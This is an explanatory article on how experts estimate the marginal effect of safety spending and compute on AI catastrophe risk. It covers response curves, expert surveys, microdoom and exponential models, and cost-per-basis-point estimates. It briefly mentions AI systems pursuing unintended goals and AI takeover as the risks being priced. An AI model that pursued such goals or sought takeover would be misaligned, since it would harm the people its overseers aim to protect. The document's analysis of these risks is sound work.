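# How experts estimate the marginal effect of money and compute on AI risk

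## What the marginal effect of resources on AI risk means

Funders and researchers use "AI risk" to mean the probability that artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe. For example, people might use AI to develop weapons or mount cyberattacks, or an AI system might pursue goals that its makers never intended. Foundations, governments and the companies that build the most capable systems try to lower this probability by funding safety research, tests for dangerous capabilities and policy work. Laboratories also devote compute (processing time on specialised chips) to this work. The marginal effect of these resources is how much the risk would fall if somebody spent a little more money or compute.

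Suppose a foundation has one more million dollars to give to AI safety, or a laboratory has one more block of chips that it could assign to safety research or to training its next model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) is about the second kind of choice. Both organizations want to know how much risk the addition would remove, which is easily confused with whether safety work as a whole has been worth what it cost. Effective Altruism Concepts' *thinking at the margin*, a reference entry for people choosing what to work on, gives a simple example. If one more person in a field would add 5 units of value while the people already in it average close to 10, that person should use the 5, not the 10, to decide whether to join.

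### Response curves and three kinds of effect

The response curve, R(x), gives the risk that remains when total spending on reducing it is x. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *concave and convex altruism*, uses a similar curve that measures good achieved instead of risk remaining. Its "impact function" gives the total good achieved for each total input, by analogy with the production functions that economists use to relate a firm's output to its labour and materials.

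The marginal effect at x is −R′(x), the slope of the response curve with the sign reversed so that a fall in risk counts as positive. The average effect is (R(0) − R(x))/x, the total fall in risk so far per dollar spent. Funders give money in whole grants, so they also need the block effect, R(x) − R(x + b), which is the fall in risk from a sizeable addition b, such as a grant or a doubled budget. Dividing the block effect by b gives the average effect per dollar of that addition, which approaches the marginal effect as b shrinks.

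Two units are useful because the numbers involved are small. A basis point of risk is one hundredth of a percentage point. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million probability of existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent loss, so a hundred microdooms make one basis point. The microdoom comes from *microdooms averted by working on ai safety*, a forum post that presents a few deliberately simple models.

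In an invented example, risk is 10% with no spending, 9% at $100 million and 8.6% at $200 million. The full $200 million removes 1.4 percentage points, an average of 0.7 points per $100 million, but the first $100 million removes a full point and the second only 0.4. At $200 million of spending, a funder who relies on the average will expect the next million dollars to remove 70 microdooms. If returns keep diminishing, the true figure is at most 40. It is probably lower, because 40 is the average over the second $100 million and the next million comes after that. At the average rate, removing one basis point of risk would cost about $1.4 million, but the funder should expect to pay $2.5 million or more.

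Diminishing returns are common but not guaranteed. If risk were instead 10% with no spending, 9.9% at $100 million and 9% at $200 million, the second $100 million would reduce risk by 0.9 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.5 points per $100 million. A funder who stopped to evaluate after the first $100 million would have seen a reduction of only 0.1 points and might well have given up.

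| Total spent | Risk, diminishing returns | Removed by latest $100 million | Average per $100 million | Risk, threshold | Removed by latest $100 million | Average per $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | – | – | 10% | – | – |
| $100 million | 9% | 1.0 points | 1.0 points | 9.9% | 0.1 points | 0.1 points |
| $200 million | 8.6% | 0.4 points | 0.7 points | 9% | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |

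*Concave and convex altruism* describes several mechanisms that can produce the threshold pattern. A project may have fixed costs, like a mine that yields nothing until someone buys the machinery. It may be lumpy, so that half the project is worth much less than half as much as the whole. It may aim at a yes-or-no decision, where effort makes little difference until it is enough to change the outcome. Many curves are probably S-shaped, with increasing returns at first and diminishing returns later, so the marginal effect can be above or below the average.

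If A(x) is the average effect of spending x and M(x) is the marginal effect at that level, then A′(x) = (M(x) − A(x))/x. The average rises with spending exactly when the marginal effect is above it, and falls when the marginal effect is below it. A funder therefore can't infer the marginal effect from the average at a single level of spending, but can learn quite a lot about it from how the average has changed with spending. For AI risk, this would require two trustworthy averages.

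The possible size of the gap is clearer in medicine, where the costs and the test's accuracy are known. *Cost-effectiveness analysis* (Baker, 1999), a teaching page on health economics, works through an example that Neuhauser and Lewicki published in 1975. Before then, the American Cancer Society had been recommending six successive stool tests for colon cancer. In a population of 10,000, 72 people have the cancer, and each test catches eleven out of twelve of the cases that earlier tests missed. All six tests together cost $175,749, or $2,441 per cancer found. The sixth test costs $12,494 and finds an average of 0.0003 additional cancers, which works out to $47.1 million per cancer, about 19,000 times the average for all six. The society later reduced the number of tests it recommended.

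Even in this example, nobody had observed how many extra cancers the sixth test finds. By Baker's figures, a health service would have to screen around 38 million people to find one. The $47.1 million figure follows from an assumption, which Neuhauser and Lewicki made and Baker accepts, that a cancer missed by one test is no more likely than any other to be missed by the next. If some tumours seldom bleed, the later tests would have quite different yields, but the average over six tests would hardly change because the first test finds most of the cancers. Marginal effects often depend on the shape of the curve at its far end, where there is the least data.

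### What an estimate has to specify

Experts can estimate a quantity only after someone has defined it exactly. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis in Scientific Assessments* requires this step in every method of obtaining probabilities from experts. Defining the effect of money on AI risk takes some work.

An estimate of how much resources reduce AI risk depends on which catastrophe it covers and by what date. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts about 24 AI risks over the five years to late 2030. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it involved, for instance, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On that definition, the experts put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with dangerous capabilities at 21.5%, assuming that companies and governments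 carry on as they are. Earlier forecasting tournaments used stricter definitions, 800 million deaths in one of them, and produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. Without a stated definition, readers can't tell whether a claim that a programme "removes one point of AI risk" is modest or impossible, because a risk of 0.35% can't fall by a whole percentage point.

The time span can matter just as much. Microdooms measure total existential risk, not the risk in any one period. A commenter on *microdooms averted by working on ai safety* pointed out that two people who agree on how much some work lowers the risk over a given period can still differ a hundredfold on how many microdooms it averts, if one of them believes the dangerous period is a hundred times shorter. That person thinks the work addresses most of the danger there will ever be.

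A reduction in risk can be measured in absolute or relative terms. Going from 20% to 10% and going from 70% to 60% are both absolute reductions of ten percentage points, but the first cuts the risk by half and the second by a seventh. Basis points and microdooms are absolute units. Many people find it more natural to think in relative terms ("this research agenda might cut the risk by a tenth"), and converting their estimates to absolute units requires knowing the starting level of risk. If two experts agree that some work would cut the risk by a tenth, but one puts the risk at 2% and the other at 50%, their estimates of the absolute reduction are 0.2 and 5 percentage points, a 25-fold difference.

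The survey by Saeri and colleagues illustrates the difference between absolute and relative reductions in risk. They also asked about a scenario in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" against AI risks. In that scenario, the estimated chance of catastrophe fell by about ten points for both dangerous capabilities, to 12%, and competitive races between developers, to 7%. In relative terms, the efforts removed a little under half of the risk from capabilities and nearly three fifths of the risk from racing. Saeri and colleagues caution that the biggest absolute falls may occur partly because a risk that starts high has further to drop.

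A marginal effect is also specific to a level of current spending, so an estimate that omits that level is incomplete. The same is true of labour. *microdooms averted by working on ai safety* models diminishing returns, and in its model the effect of one additional career is very sensitive to how many people already work in the field. Estimators have to say whether total spending includes only philanthropic grants or also the laboratories' own safety teams, and whether it is spending per year or everything to date.

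On any accounting, total spending on AI safety is small beside the world economy. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts spending on safety and alignment research (alignment means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) at close to zero percent of world GDP, and tiny even next to the AI industry's own research spending. It concludes that underinvestment is colossal. That may be right, but the conclusion rests on the largest possible block effect. The paper compares a future with risky AI to one in which the benefits are certain, and works out what share of consumption society should give up every year to have the safe one. This doesn't show how much risk the next dollar would remove. When total spending is low, the next dollar does a great deal if returns diminish from the start, but it may do little if spending has to reach a threshold first.

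R(x) has only one argument because the split of money among recipients is taken as given. Each recipient has its own response curve, so a million dollars will have different effects at different research groups. Effective Altruism Concepts notes that the area that ought to receive the most resources in total may not be the best place for the next dollar, if plenty of money has already gone there. A ranking of recipients by marginal effect also does not always hold for larger sums. In one example from *concave and convex altruism*, project A has the higher marginal effect at first, but project B has increasing returns and overtakes it. A donor who always funds the project with the higher marginal effect never reaches the steep part of B's curve, and with a big enough budget would have done more good by putting everything into B from the start.

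The counterfactual is what would have happened without the resource, including what other funders would have done with their own money. Suppose a foundation gives a project $1 million and another donor responds by withdrawing $600,000. Total spending on the project rises by $400,000, so the grant has about 40% of the effect the foundation expected, plus whatever the other donor's $600,000 achieves elsewhere. A grant can also attract money that the project would not otherwise have received.

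*Concave and convex altruism* argues that when returns diminish everywhere, donors can mostly ignore each other's plans and fund the best opportunity they see. When returns increase, donors have to take each other's plans into account. For example, if ten donors face ten identical projects that each need all ten contributions to get going, it doesn't matter which project they support as long as they all support the same one. In the threshold case above, a donor who supplies half of the second $100 million may get almost nothing for it unless somebody else supplies the rest.

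### Asking experts, and why nobody can check the answer directly

Since no instrument measures R(x), its values have to come from judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining such judgements as numbers. Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, defines it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity" or process in their field, often in the form of probability distributions. The paper behind that talk, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), warns about overconfidence and treating elicitation as a cheap substitute for research. It also distinguishes topics on which some people know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. It is unclear which group the effect of a million dollars on AI risk belongs to.

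Saeri and colleagues' survey of 272 experts is an elicitation of this kind. It used the Delphi method, in which participants anonymously gave ratings and reasons over three rounds, read their peers' responses, and could revise their own. For AI misalignment, the danger of systems pursuing the wrong goals, the pragmatic mitigations lowered the estimated chance of catastrophe by 8 points, to 9%. That is the effect of the mitigations as a block. Saeri and colleagues deliberately specified no budget, because they feared that a figure such as a percentage of GDP would anchor participants on a number whose practical meaning even specialists do not know. They acknowledge that different experts may therefore have had different policy packages in mind. So the 8 points cannot be converted into a price per basis point, let alone a marginal effect. They describe their probabilities as summaries of expert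 belief, not as calibrated frequencies.

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance happens. Checking this requires many events with known outcomes, but an AI catastrophe would be a single future event. A grant's effect is even harder to check, because it is the difference between the probability of catastrophe with the grant and the probability without it, and we can observe only one of those cases.

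In the earlier example, the second $100 million lowers the risk from 9% to 8.6%. If funders spend the money and no catastrophe follows, that outcome is hardly evidence for the estimate. It had a probability of 91.4% if the estimate was right and 91% if the money did nothing, so it favours the estimate by a ratio of only 1.004 to 1. Even an experimenter who could rerun history with and without the money would need roughly 80,000 runs of each kind to have a good chance of telling 9% from 8.6%. Researchers can test experts on effects that can be observed, but they then need to argue separately that skill at predicting those effects carries over to AI risk.

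## Models that link spending to risk

Since nobody can observe the response curve, people who want to estimate it usually choose a formula for its shape and then fill in a few parameters. The choice of formula alone settles much of what they want to know, including how the marginal effect compares with the average effect. If B(x) = R(0) − R(x) is the total risk that spending x removes, the marginal effect divided by the average effect is xB′(x)/B(x). Economists call this ratio the elasticity of B, the percentage by which B grows when spending grows by one percent. With constant returns, the ratio is 1. If the risk removed grows with the square root of spending, the ratio is one half at every budget, whether the total removed is a thousandth of a percentage point or ten points.

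An expert who accepts such a formula and has an estimate of the average effect can calculate the marginal effect without further judgement. The formulas that researchers have applied to AI risk imply ratios of marginal to average effect from about one sixth to well above 1.

### Logarithmic returns

Owen Cotton-Barratt's 2014 lecture at All Souls College, Oxford, *Prioritising under uncertainty*, presented simple models for problems of unknown difficulty. The written version, the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, concerns one-off problems, such as building an economical fusion reactor, where nobody knows the difficulty even to the nearest power of ten. Suppose that solving the problem takes an amount of resources D, and that spending less than D achieves nothing. If D could plausibly lie anywhere between x and y, and every doubling in that range is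 equally likely to contain it, the chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is ln(z/x)/ln(y/x). Each doubling of total spending therefore adds the same chance of success, and one more unit adds about 1/(z ln(y/x)), which is inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

So a smooth logarithmic curve can describe expectations about a problem whose real response curve is a single step. Suppose people have spent z and the problem remains unsolved. They can rule out that it takes z or less to solve, so the chance that the next unit succeeds becomes 1/(z ln(y/z)). This is a little higher than their initial estimate for that unit, even though the average effect of the spending so far is zero.

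*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt 2015) extended the idea from single problems to whole fields. Suppose the difficulties of a field's many problems span several orders of magnitude, harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones, and no single discovery is worth far more than the others. Each order of magnitude then holds a similar number of problems with a similar total benefit, but takes ten times the resources of the one before. The field's returns should therefore look roughly logarithmic in hindsight as well as in advance.

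The theory predicts that if resources grow exponentially, progress will be linear in time. As evidence, Cotton-Barratt cites new drug approvals in the United States, which have followed a roughly straight line despite exponentially growing resources, and Nicholas Rescher's 1978 finding of the same pattern in counts of first-rate scientific discoveries. He says the theory fails at the very start and very end of a field, and early returns may be higher than the logarithm implies. He cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields and square-root behaviour in new ones, though it counted first-rate contributors, and it's unclear how well that tracks progress. Because AI safety is a young field, the square root, with its ratio of one half, is at least as plausible as the logarithm.

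Funders use both logarithmic and power curves. The foundation Open Philanthropy thinks of returns to grantmaking as "logarithmic by default", perhaps mostly for convenience, according to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, a forum post on how the spread of available projects determines the shape of returns. Open Philanthropy used a power curve with a parameter of 0.375 for the charity evaluator GiveWell. On that curve, total good grows as spending to the power 0.625, so the marginal effect per dollar is 62.5% of the average at any budget.

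### The microdoom calculation

The forum post that introduced the microdoom applies a logarithmic curve to people instead of money. It assumes that 350 people work on AI safety, that the ideal number would be 100,000, and that a field of that size would cut existential risk by 20 percentage points. It concludes that one additional career averts 49 microdooms.

The formula B(n) = 0.2 × ln(n)/ln(100,000), where B(n) is the risk removed by a field of n people, reproduces this figure. Going from 350 to 351 people averts 49.6 microdooms, or 49.4 if the formula uses n + 1 instead of n. The formula also implies that the existing 350 people have already removed 10.2 percentage points of risk, an average of 291 microdooms each, which is 5.9 times the effect of the 351st person.

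The ratio of 5.9 is ln(350), so it doesn't depend on the 20 points or the 100,000. If the ideal field would remove only 2 points, the marginal and average effects would both be a tenth as large and the ratio would be the same. The ratio does depend on where the curve starts, and the post starts it at one person. This implies that the second person to join the field averted about 12,000 microdooms, and that the first 19 people achieved half of what all 350 have. Cotton-Barratt's argument doesn't support this, because it doesn't cover the beginning of a field. If the curve starts at 20 people instead, with the other assumptions unchanged, the next career averts 67 microdooms and the average is 192, so the ratio falls below three. If a logarithmic curve in dollars started at the first dollar, the average effect after $100 million would be 18 times the marginal effect.

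A separate model in the same post assumes that individual contributions follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few people account for most of the total. It also assumes that the current 350 people together reduce risk by 10 percentage points, and that a tenth of them are responsible for nine tenths of that reduction. Under these assumptions, the median professional averts 31 microdooms and the one at the 90th percentile averts 269. The few people at the top raise the mean to 286, above the 90th percentile.

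That mean comes from dividing a 10-point reduction in risk, which the post assumes has already happened, among 350 people. Nobody joins the field in this model, so the mean is an average effect. One reader noticed that the size of the ideal workforce made no difference to the results, and asked whether an extra professional shouldn't matter less if the ideal were 10 million people instead of 100,000. On the logarithmic curve, the effect of the next career would fall to 35 microdooms, but the Pareto model doesn't include the ideal size.

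The two models happen to give almost the same figure for the points removed in the past, 10.2 and 10. So 49 and 286 are roughly the marginal and average effects on one curve, rather than competing estimates of the same thing.

Another calculation in the post assumes that growing from 350 to 10,000 people would reduce risk by 10 percentage points, with each additional person contributing equally. That averages 10 microdooms per person over the whole expansion. The logarithmic curve gives a reduction of 5.8 points for the same expansion, or an average of 6 microdooms per person, about an eighth of what it gives for the next person added. The post concludes that every model supports at least one microdoom per additional professional, but the Pareto figures can't support that because they describe only people who are already there.

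### Exponential approach to a floor

Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats the question as one of ordinary cost-benefit analysis. During the Covid-19 pandemic, he points out, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. In his model, society divides its income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk, which either happens or doesn't at the end of a period of T years. The risk that remains after spending x is

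δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx).

The risk with no spending is δ₀, which Jones sets at 1%. φ is the share of that risk that spending can eliminate. Jones sets it at one half, so even unlimited spending leaves a risk of 0.5%. N is the number of people who each spend x, and α determines how quickly spending lowers the risk towards that minimum. Jones chooses units in which N is 1 and x is the share of GDP spent on mitigation throughout the period.

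Few people have an intuition for α, so Jones derives it from ξ, the fraction of the removable risk that society would eliminate by spending all of GDP for one year. The conversion is αN = −T ln(1 − ξ). With ξ at one half and T at ten years, αN is 6.93. His August 2025 slides state the assumption more simply, as a year's GDP cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%.

At these values, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. The table below gives the marginal and average effects along his curve, in basis points of risk for each 1% of GDP sustained over the decade. The figures come from putting his baseline values into the formula.

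| Share of GDP spent | Marginal effect | Average effect | Marginal ÷ average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.97 |
| 5% | 2.5 | 2.9 | 0.84 |
| 15.8% (optimum) | 1.2 | 2.1 | 0.55 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.30 |

On Jones's curve, the marginal effect of spending is a little over half the average effect at the optimum. The two are nearly equal when spending is close to zero percent of GDP, as actual spending on AI safety is. Both Jones's curve and the microdoom model's logarithmic curve have diminishing returns at every level of spending. At today's spending, though, using the average in place of the marginal effect would give almost the right answer on Jones's curve but an answer off by a factor of six in the microdoom model.

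Jones also expresses his result as a spending rule, s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V, where s is the share of GDP to spend, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of a person's remaining life relative to a year's consumption. V is about 180 if a life is worth $10 million and annual consumption is $56,000. The elasticity η is the percentage by which remaining risk falls when spending rises by one percent. Jones finds it plausible that η is at least 0.01. With η at 0.01 and a 1% risk, the rule gives a budget of about 1.8% of GDP. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, put two question marks over the step that uses this 0.01 in his slides, *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*

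The elasticity in the rule compares the marginal effect of spending with the risk that remains. At Jones's optimum it is 0.275, while the ratio of marginal to average effect, which is based on the risk that spending has removed, is 0.55. The elasticity also varies with the level of spending. It is zero at zero spending, where the marginal effect is greatest, because a one percent increase from zero adds no money. At the baseline values it reaches 0.01 when spending is about 0.3% of GDP. An elasticity is therefore of little use for estimating the effect of the next dollar unless the level of spending is also given.

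### Where the effectiveness number comes from

Jones assumes values for ξ rather than asking experts or estimating it from data. He considers values from 0 to 0.99, nearly the full range the definition allows. With the other parameters at baseline, the first 1% of GDP spent would remove risk at a rate of 1.1 basis points if ξ is 0.2, 8 if it is 0.8 and 23 if it is 0.99.

The optimal budget varies much less. It rises from 7.2% of GDP when ξ is 0.2 to 15.8% at 0.5, then falls to 12.5% at 0.8. The budget is small when mitigation is weak because spending achieves little, and it falls when mitigation is very strong because the first dollars achieve most of the reduction in risk. A government could therefore agree with Jones about the rough size of the budget while being wrong by a factor of seven about the effect of the first dollar.

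ξ is also defined by the effect of a very large block of spending, a whole year's GDP, and only the exponential formula converts that into a marginal effect at today's spending. Suppose an expert studied the matter and agreed that spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The initial reduction per 1% of GDP would then be 3.5 basis points on Jones's curve and 2.5 on a straight line. On a curve with a threshold, it could be zero.

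Jones ran 10 million simulations, each with parameters drawn at random from uniform distributions. Initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 1, ξ from 0 to 0.99, the value of a life from 0.5 to 1.5 times the baseline, and the period from 5 to 20 years. The optimal budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. These percentages show how the answer varies over the ranges he chose, and aren't probabilities checked against experience. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

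Whether a run gives a zero budget depends on the shape of the curve as well as the ranges. In Jones's model, the best budget is zero when ξT multiplied by the society's willingness to pay, in years of GDP, is less than about 1. At baseline this product is 3. The test covers only the first dollar, which is enough on his curve because no later dollar does more than the first. If the curve had a threshold, a large programme could be well worth its cost even if the first dollar failed the test.

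Lashkari questioned whether society can choose its spending on safety separately from how intensively it develops AI. Most of the mitigation proposals he looked at would also affect development, which Jones's formula doesn't account for. If a safety programme slows development, or makes companies confident enough to speed it up, δ₀ changes along with x, and the slope of δ(x) is only part of the marginal effect.

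### From exponential hazard to an S-shaped curve

Some more recent models apply the exponential to the hazard, meaning the rate at which catastrophe can occur. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the hazard comes from building and running more capable AI and is proportional to e^(−S), where S is the stock of knowledge built up by safety research. Adding 0.69 to S therefore halves the hazard. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) has a similar structure, with a calibration in which a year of safety research multiplies all later hazard by about 0.36.

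That number also comes from judgement. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* states that the productivity of safety research is unknown, and fits it to the views of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* sets it by assuming that a 12-month pause would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%.

The probability of catastrophe in these models is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the total hazard over the dangerous period. If all the safety research comes before the danger begins, a starting probability of 75% falls to 39% after one year of research, 16% after two and 6% after three, so returns diminish much as they do for Jones. But if H starts at 10, which makes catastrophe practically certain, the first year of research lowers the probability by only 3 percentage points, the second by 25 and the third by 35. Additional knowledge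 has the greatest effect when the probability of catastrophe is about 63%. Two people could therefore agree that each year of research cuts the hazard by the same proportion, but disagree about whether returns are rising or falling because they start from different levels of risk.

### Thresholds and S-curves

People who write about AI alignment often describe this disagreement in terms of a "logistic success curve". The curve's slope is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so it is steepest at 50% and nearly flat at either end. Some pessimists think the chance of survival is so low that doubling it would leave it near zero. *Success without dignity*, an essay on avoiding AI takeover, argues that we are in the region "where marginal effort is most valuable", rather than stuck at the bottom of the curve.

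An optimist and a pessimist can agree on how good a piece of research is and still disagree tenfold about how much risk it removed. If an advance cuts the odds of catastrophe by about half, the optimist's estimate of the risk might fall from 20% to 10%, while the pessimist's might fall only from 99% to 98%.

On the lower part of the curve, the marginal effect is larger than the average effect. If everything spent so far has raised the chance of success from 0.1% to 1%, a logistic curve puts the marginal effect at about two and a half times the average. With a sharper threshold, it could be any multiple. Some efforts have a minimum scale that is fairly obvious in advance. Nobody could have developed a Covid vaccine and distributed it to billions of people for $2 million, so going from $1 million to $2 million would have barely raised the chance of success, unless the early money attracted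 more. The Global Priorities Project points out that if a task of unknown difficulty also includes a predictable component that takes 1,000 units, returns can't be logarithmic below 1,000.

Nobody knows where a threshold would be for AI safety. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* tries to estimate it by comparing person-years of work. It puts the safety of steam engines at 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, the Apollo programme and the rocketry behind it at 3.3 to 3.7 million, and the work done so far on AI safety at 3,600 to 27,000. Its guess is that alignment is 10 to 20% done. These figures are very rough. They are largely estimates from language models, whose answers differed considerably on how much AI safety work had taken place.

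Even so, they show how the logarithmic formula handles an unknown threshold. If 10,000 person-years of work have not solved the problem, and the total needed could be anything up to 30,000, with every doubling equally likely, one more person-year has a 91-in-a-million chance of completing the work. If the upper limit is 3.5 million, the chance is 17 in a million. Raising the upper limit more than a hundredfold reduces the marginal effect only about fivefold, so someone who is really uncertain about the threshold shouldn't be too discouraged by the possibility that it is far away.

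This holds only if the work counts towards the threshold. The same essay says alignment may resemble an unsolved maths problem, where success needs an idea that few or no people are pursuing. In that case, most of the person-years so far may have contributed nothing, and neither would more work of the same kind. A curve based only on total spending can't represent this, because the effect of a grant would depend on which ideas it funded as well as on its size.

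### The asteroid comparison

In *Existential AI risk*, a discussion of Jones's paper, Judith Chevalier (2025) looks at what governments actually spend on another extinction threat, asteroids. She estimates the annual risk to the United States at about 2.4 in a million. This adds the annual chance of a civilisation-ending impact, about 1 in 700,000, to 2% of the chance of a city-killing one, which is 1 in 20,000. She uses 2% because the United States covers about that share of the earth's surface.

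NASA began serious work on deflection in 2015, and in 2022 its DART mission changed the path of a harmless asteroid. Chevalier guesses that these efforts have permanently halved the risk. Over ten years, that lowers the risk by 12 in a million, which would save about 4,100 lives in expectation among 340 million Americans. She puts the cost at a generous $3 billion, or roughly $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that she takes as Jones's benchmark. The country has apparently been willing to spend far less on preventing extinction than Jones's method would justify.

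The division is valid only if marginal and average effects are equal, and Chevalier explicitly assumes constant returns. The value a government places on a life is revealed by the cost of the last life it chose to save, which is higher than the average cost if returns diminish. If asteroid defence had the same ratio of marginal to average effect as Jones's curve at its optimum, the implied value would be $1.3 million. With the ratio from the microdoom model, it would be $4.3 million. To close the whole gap, the marginal effect would have to be about a tenth of the average.

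Chevalier acknowledges that worse returns, monitoring costs or a mission that exceeded planners' expectations would raise her figure, but she still thinks that spending is probably low. That seems reasonable, though the programme's returns don't seem to follow a smooth curve. Half a spacecraft would have deflected nothing, and once a test has worked, further money goes to different tasks, such as finding the remaining asteroids. The halving of risk is also her own rough guess. Unlike AI risk, the asteroid hazard is fairly well understood, and people could see that the deflection technology worked.

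### Data that could tell the curves apart

To choose between these shapes at today's spending, a funder would need to know only how much of the progress to date came from the most recent doubling of resources. That share differs greatly between the curves, as the next table shows.

| Assumed curve | Share of total effect from the latest doubling | What the next doubling would add, relative to the total so far |
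|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, from 1 to 350 people | 12% | 12% |
| Square root | 29% | 41% |
| Jones's exponential, at 0.1% of GDP | 50% | 99% |
| Logistic, after success rises from 0.1% to 1% | 76% | about 920% |

If AI safety had an agreed measure of progress, tracking it alongside the field's spending would reveal much of how returns change as spending grows. When resources grow exponentially, logarithmic returns produce linear progress, square-root returns produce exponential progress at half the growth rate of resources, and constant returns produce exponential progress at the same rate as resources. If returns depend on reaching a threshold, progress is very small at first and then large. Cotton-Barratt uses medical research to show how such a record can also help estimate the size of the effect. If investment grows by 3% a year and healthy life expectancy rises by 6 months a decade,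 then with logarithmic returns each 3% increase in total resources adds about 0.6 months of healthy life expectancy.

AI safety has no measure comparable to healthy life expectancy. Researchers could count papers, solved problems or improvements on safety tests, but these would show only how research output changes with spending. Each additional unit of research might reduce risk by more than the last, as it does in the hazard models when the starting risk is high. Returns to spending could then increase when measured in risk removed, even if they steadily diminish when measured in research output. Data on how widely open problems vary in difficulty would also help estimate research output, since the argument for logarithmic returns in a field depends on difficulty spanning several orders of magnitude.

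Questions to experts about the risk itself have to cover at least three levels of spending. Estimates of the risk with no effort and with present effort give only an average effect, which every curve in the table can match. A third estimate, for double the present effort, would distinguish between the curves. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, comes close to this format. His estimates of AI takeover risk range from 7% under a decade of internationally coordinated safety work to 75% with almost no dedicated effort. However, his five plans are ranked by political will, with no measure of how far apart they are, so the slope per dollar remains undetermined.

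Some of the most debated parameters matter little for estimating marginal effects. If φ in Jones's formula were half as large and αN twice as large, the floor on risk would rise from 0.5% to 0.75%, but the first dollar would remove exactly as much risk as before. No data from today's level of spending could distinguish the two versions, and a funder with a million dollars to give would not need to know which was correct.

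## Estimates of the cost of reducing AI risk by a given amount

Funders have to decide what to pay for a reduction in AI risk even if no one knows how risk changes with spending. People who try to help them usually estimate a price in dollars per basis point of risk reduced. Published prices range from about $5 million to $100 trillion. Much of this range arises because some people estimated what the next grant would buy, while others estimated the average cost of reducing risk or the value of a safer world.

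### The forum question of 2021

The Effective Altruism Forum is a site for people who want to do as much good as they can with their money or careers. In November 2021, a contributor asked how much that community should pay to reduce total existential risk, including risk from AI, by 0.01%.

The contributor's own answer was to fund anything that reliably cost about $100 million per basis point, and to go up to about $300 million if the work couldn't wait. At $1 billion, the contributor would lean against funding the work but would still fund research into it. The contributor based these figures on a single unnamed project. Opinion about it had shifted from "no" to "yes" over a few years without much new evidence, so its price was presumably close to the most that funders would pay. The contributor then adjusted for possible bias in the project's favour and for money that might arrive later.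 According to a note added in September 2022, the numbers were off the cuff and probably too low, and people might base too many decisions on them.

A funding bar like this equals the marginal cost of reducing risk only if funders have already paid for every cheaper way to reduce it. One respondent estimated this cost more directly, by supposing that the community had $50 billion and asking how much the risk over the next century would rise if it lost some of the money. The first two columns below are the respondent's guesses, and the others are calculated from them.

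| Money lost | Existential risk | Rise in basis points | Dollars per basis point |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | – | – |
| $2 billion | 10.13% | 13 | $154 million |
| $5 billion | 10.35% | 35 | $143 million |
| $10 billion | 10.8% | 80 | $125 million |
| $20 billion | 12% | 200 | $100 million |
| $50 billion | 17% | 700 | $71 million |

The respondent took the price from the $2 billion row. The answer for losing the whole $50 billion gives an average cost of $71 million, so the marginal effect in these answers is 46% of the average effect, close to the 50% that a square-root curve would give. The respondent warned that the guesses might be quite wrong. But answering at six levels of funding makes it hard to mistake the average effect for the marginal one, and it lets readers check whether the answers are consistent.

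Another respondent's gut estimate was $1 billion, "probably more on the margin". This respondent thought funders were already supporting much more cost-effective projects, but saw little hope of expanding them drastically without losing cost-effectiveness. A third estimated $50 million if the money was well directed, then lowered the figure to $25 million after imagining taking the money away from existing work instead of adding to it. Adding or removing a sum that is small relative to total spending should change risk by nearly the same amount, so the halving seems to come from how the respondent framed the question.

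In one calculation, the respondent deliberately worked backwards from an existing guess that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, do 10 to 100 times as much good per dollar as global health grants. If global health grants save a life for $4,250, and a basis point of extinction risk represents 800,000 of the world's 8 billion people, then reducing the risk by one basis point costs $34 million to $340 million. The respondent called this a wrong method because it only restates the original guess in other units. The range includes the $100 million figure, but that is very weak support for it.

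Several people instead estimated the value of reducing the risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). One valued 7 billion lives at $5,000 each, which makes a basis point worth $3.5 billion. Another treated the future as an endless stream of consumption and got $70 billion with a discount rate of 5% a year, $333 billion with 3%, and $100 trillion with 0.01%. *The Economics of p(doom)* reaches a similarly high valuation with a different method, concluding that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year even if the risk is about 1%.

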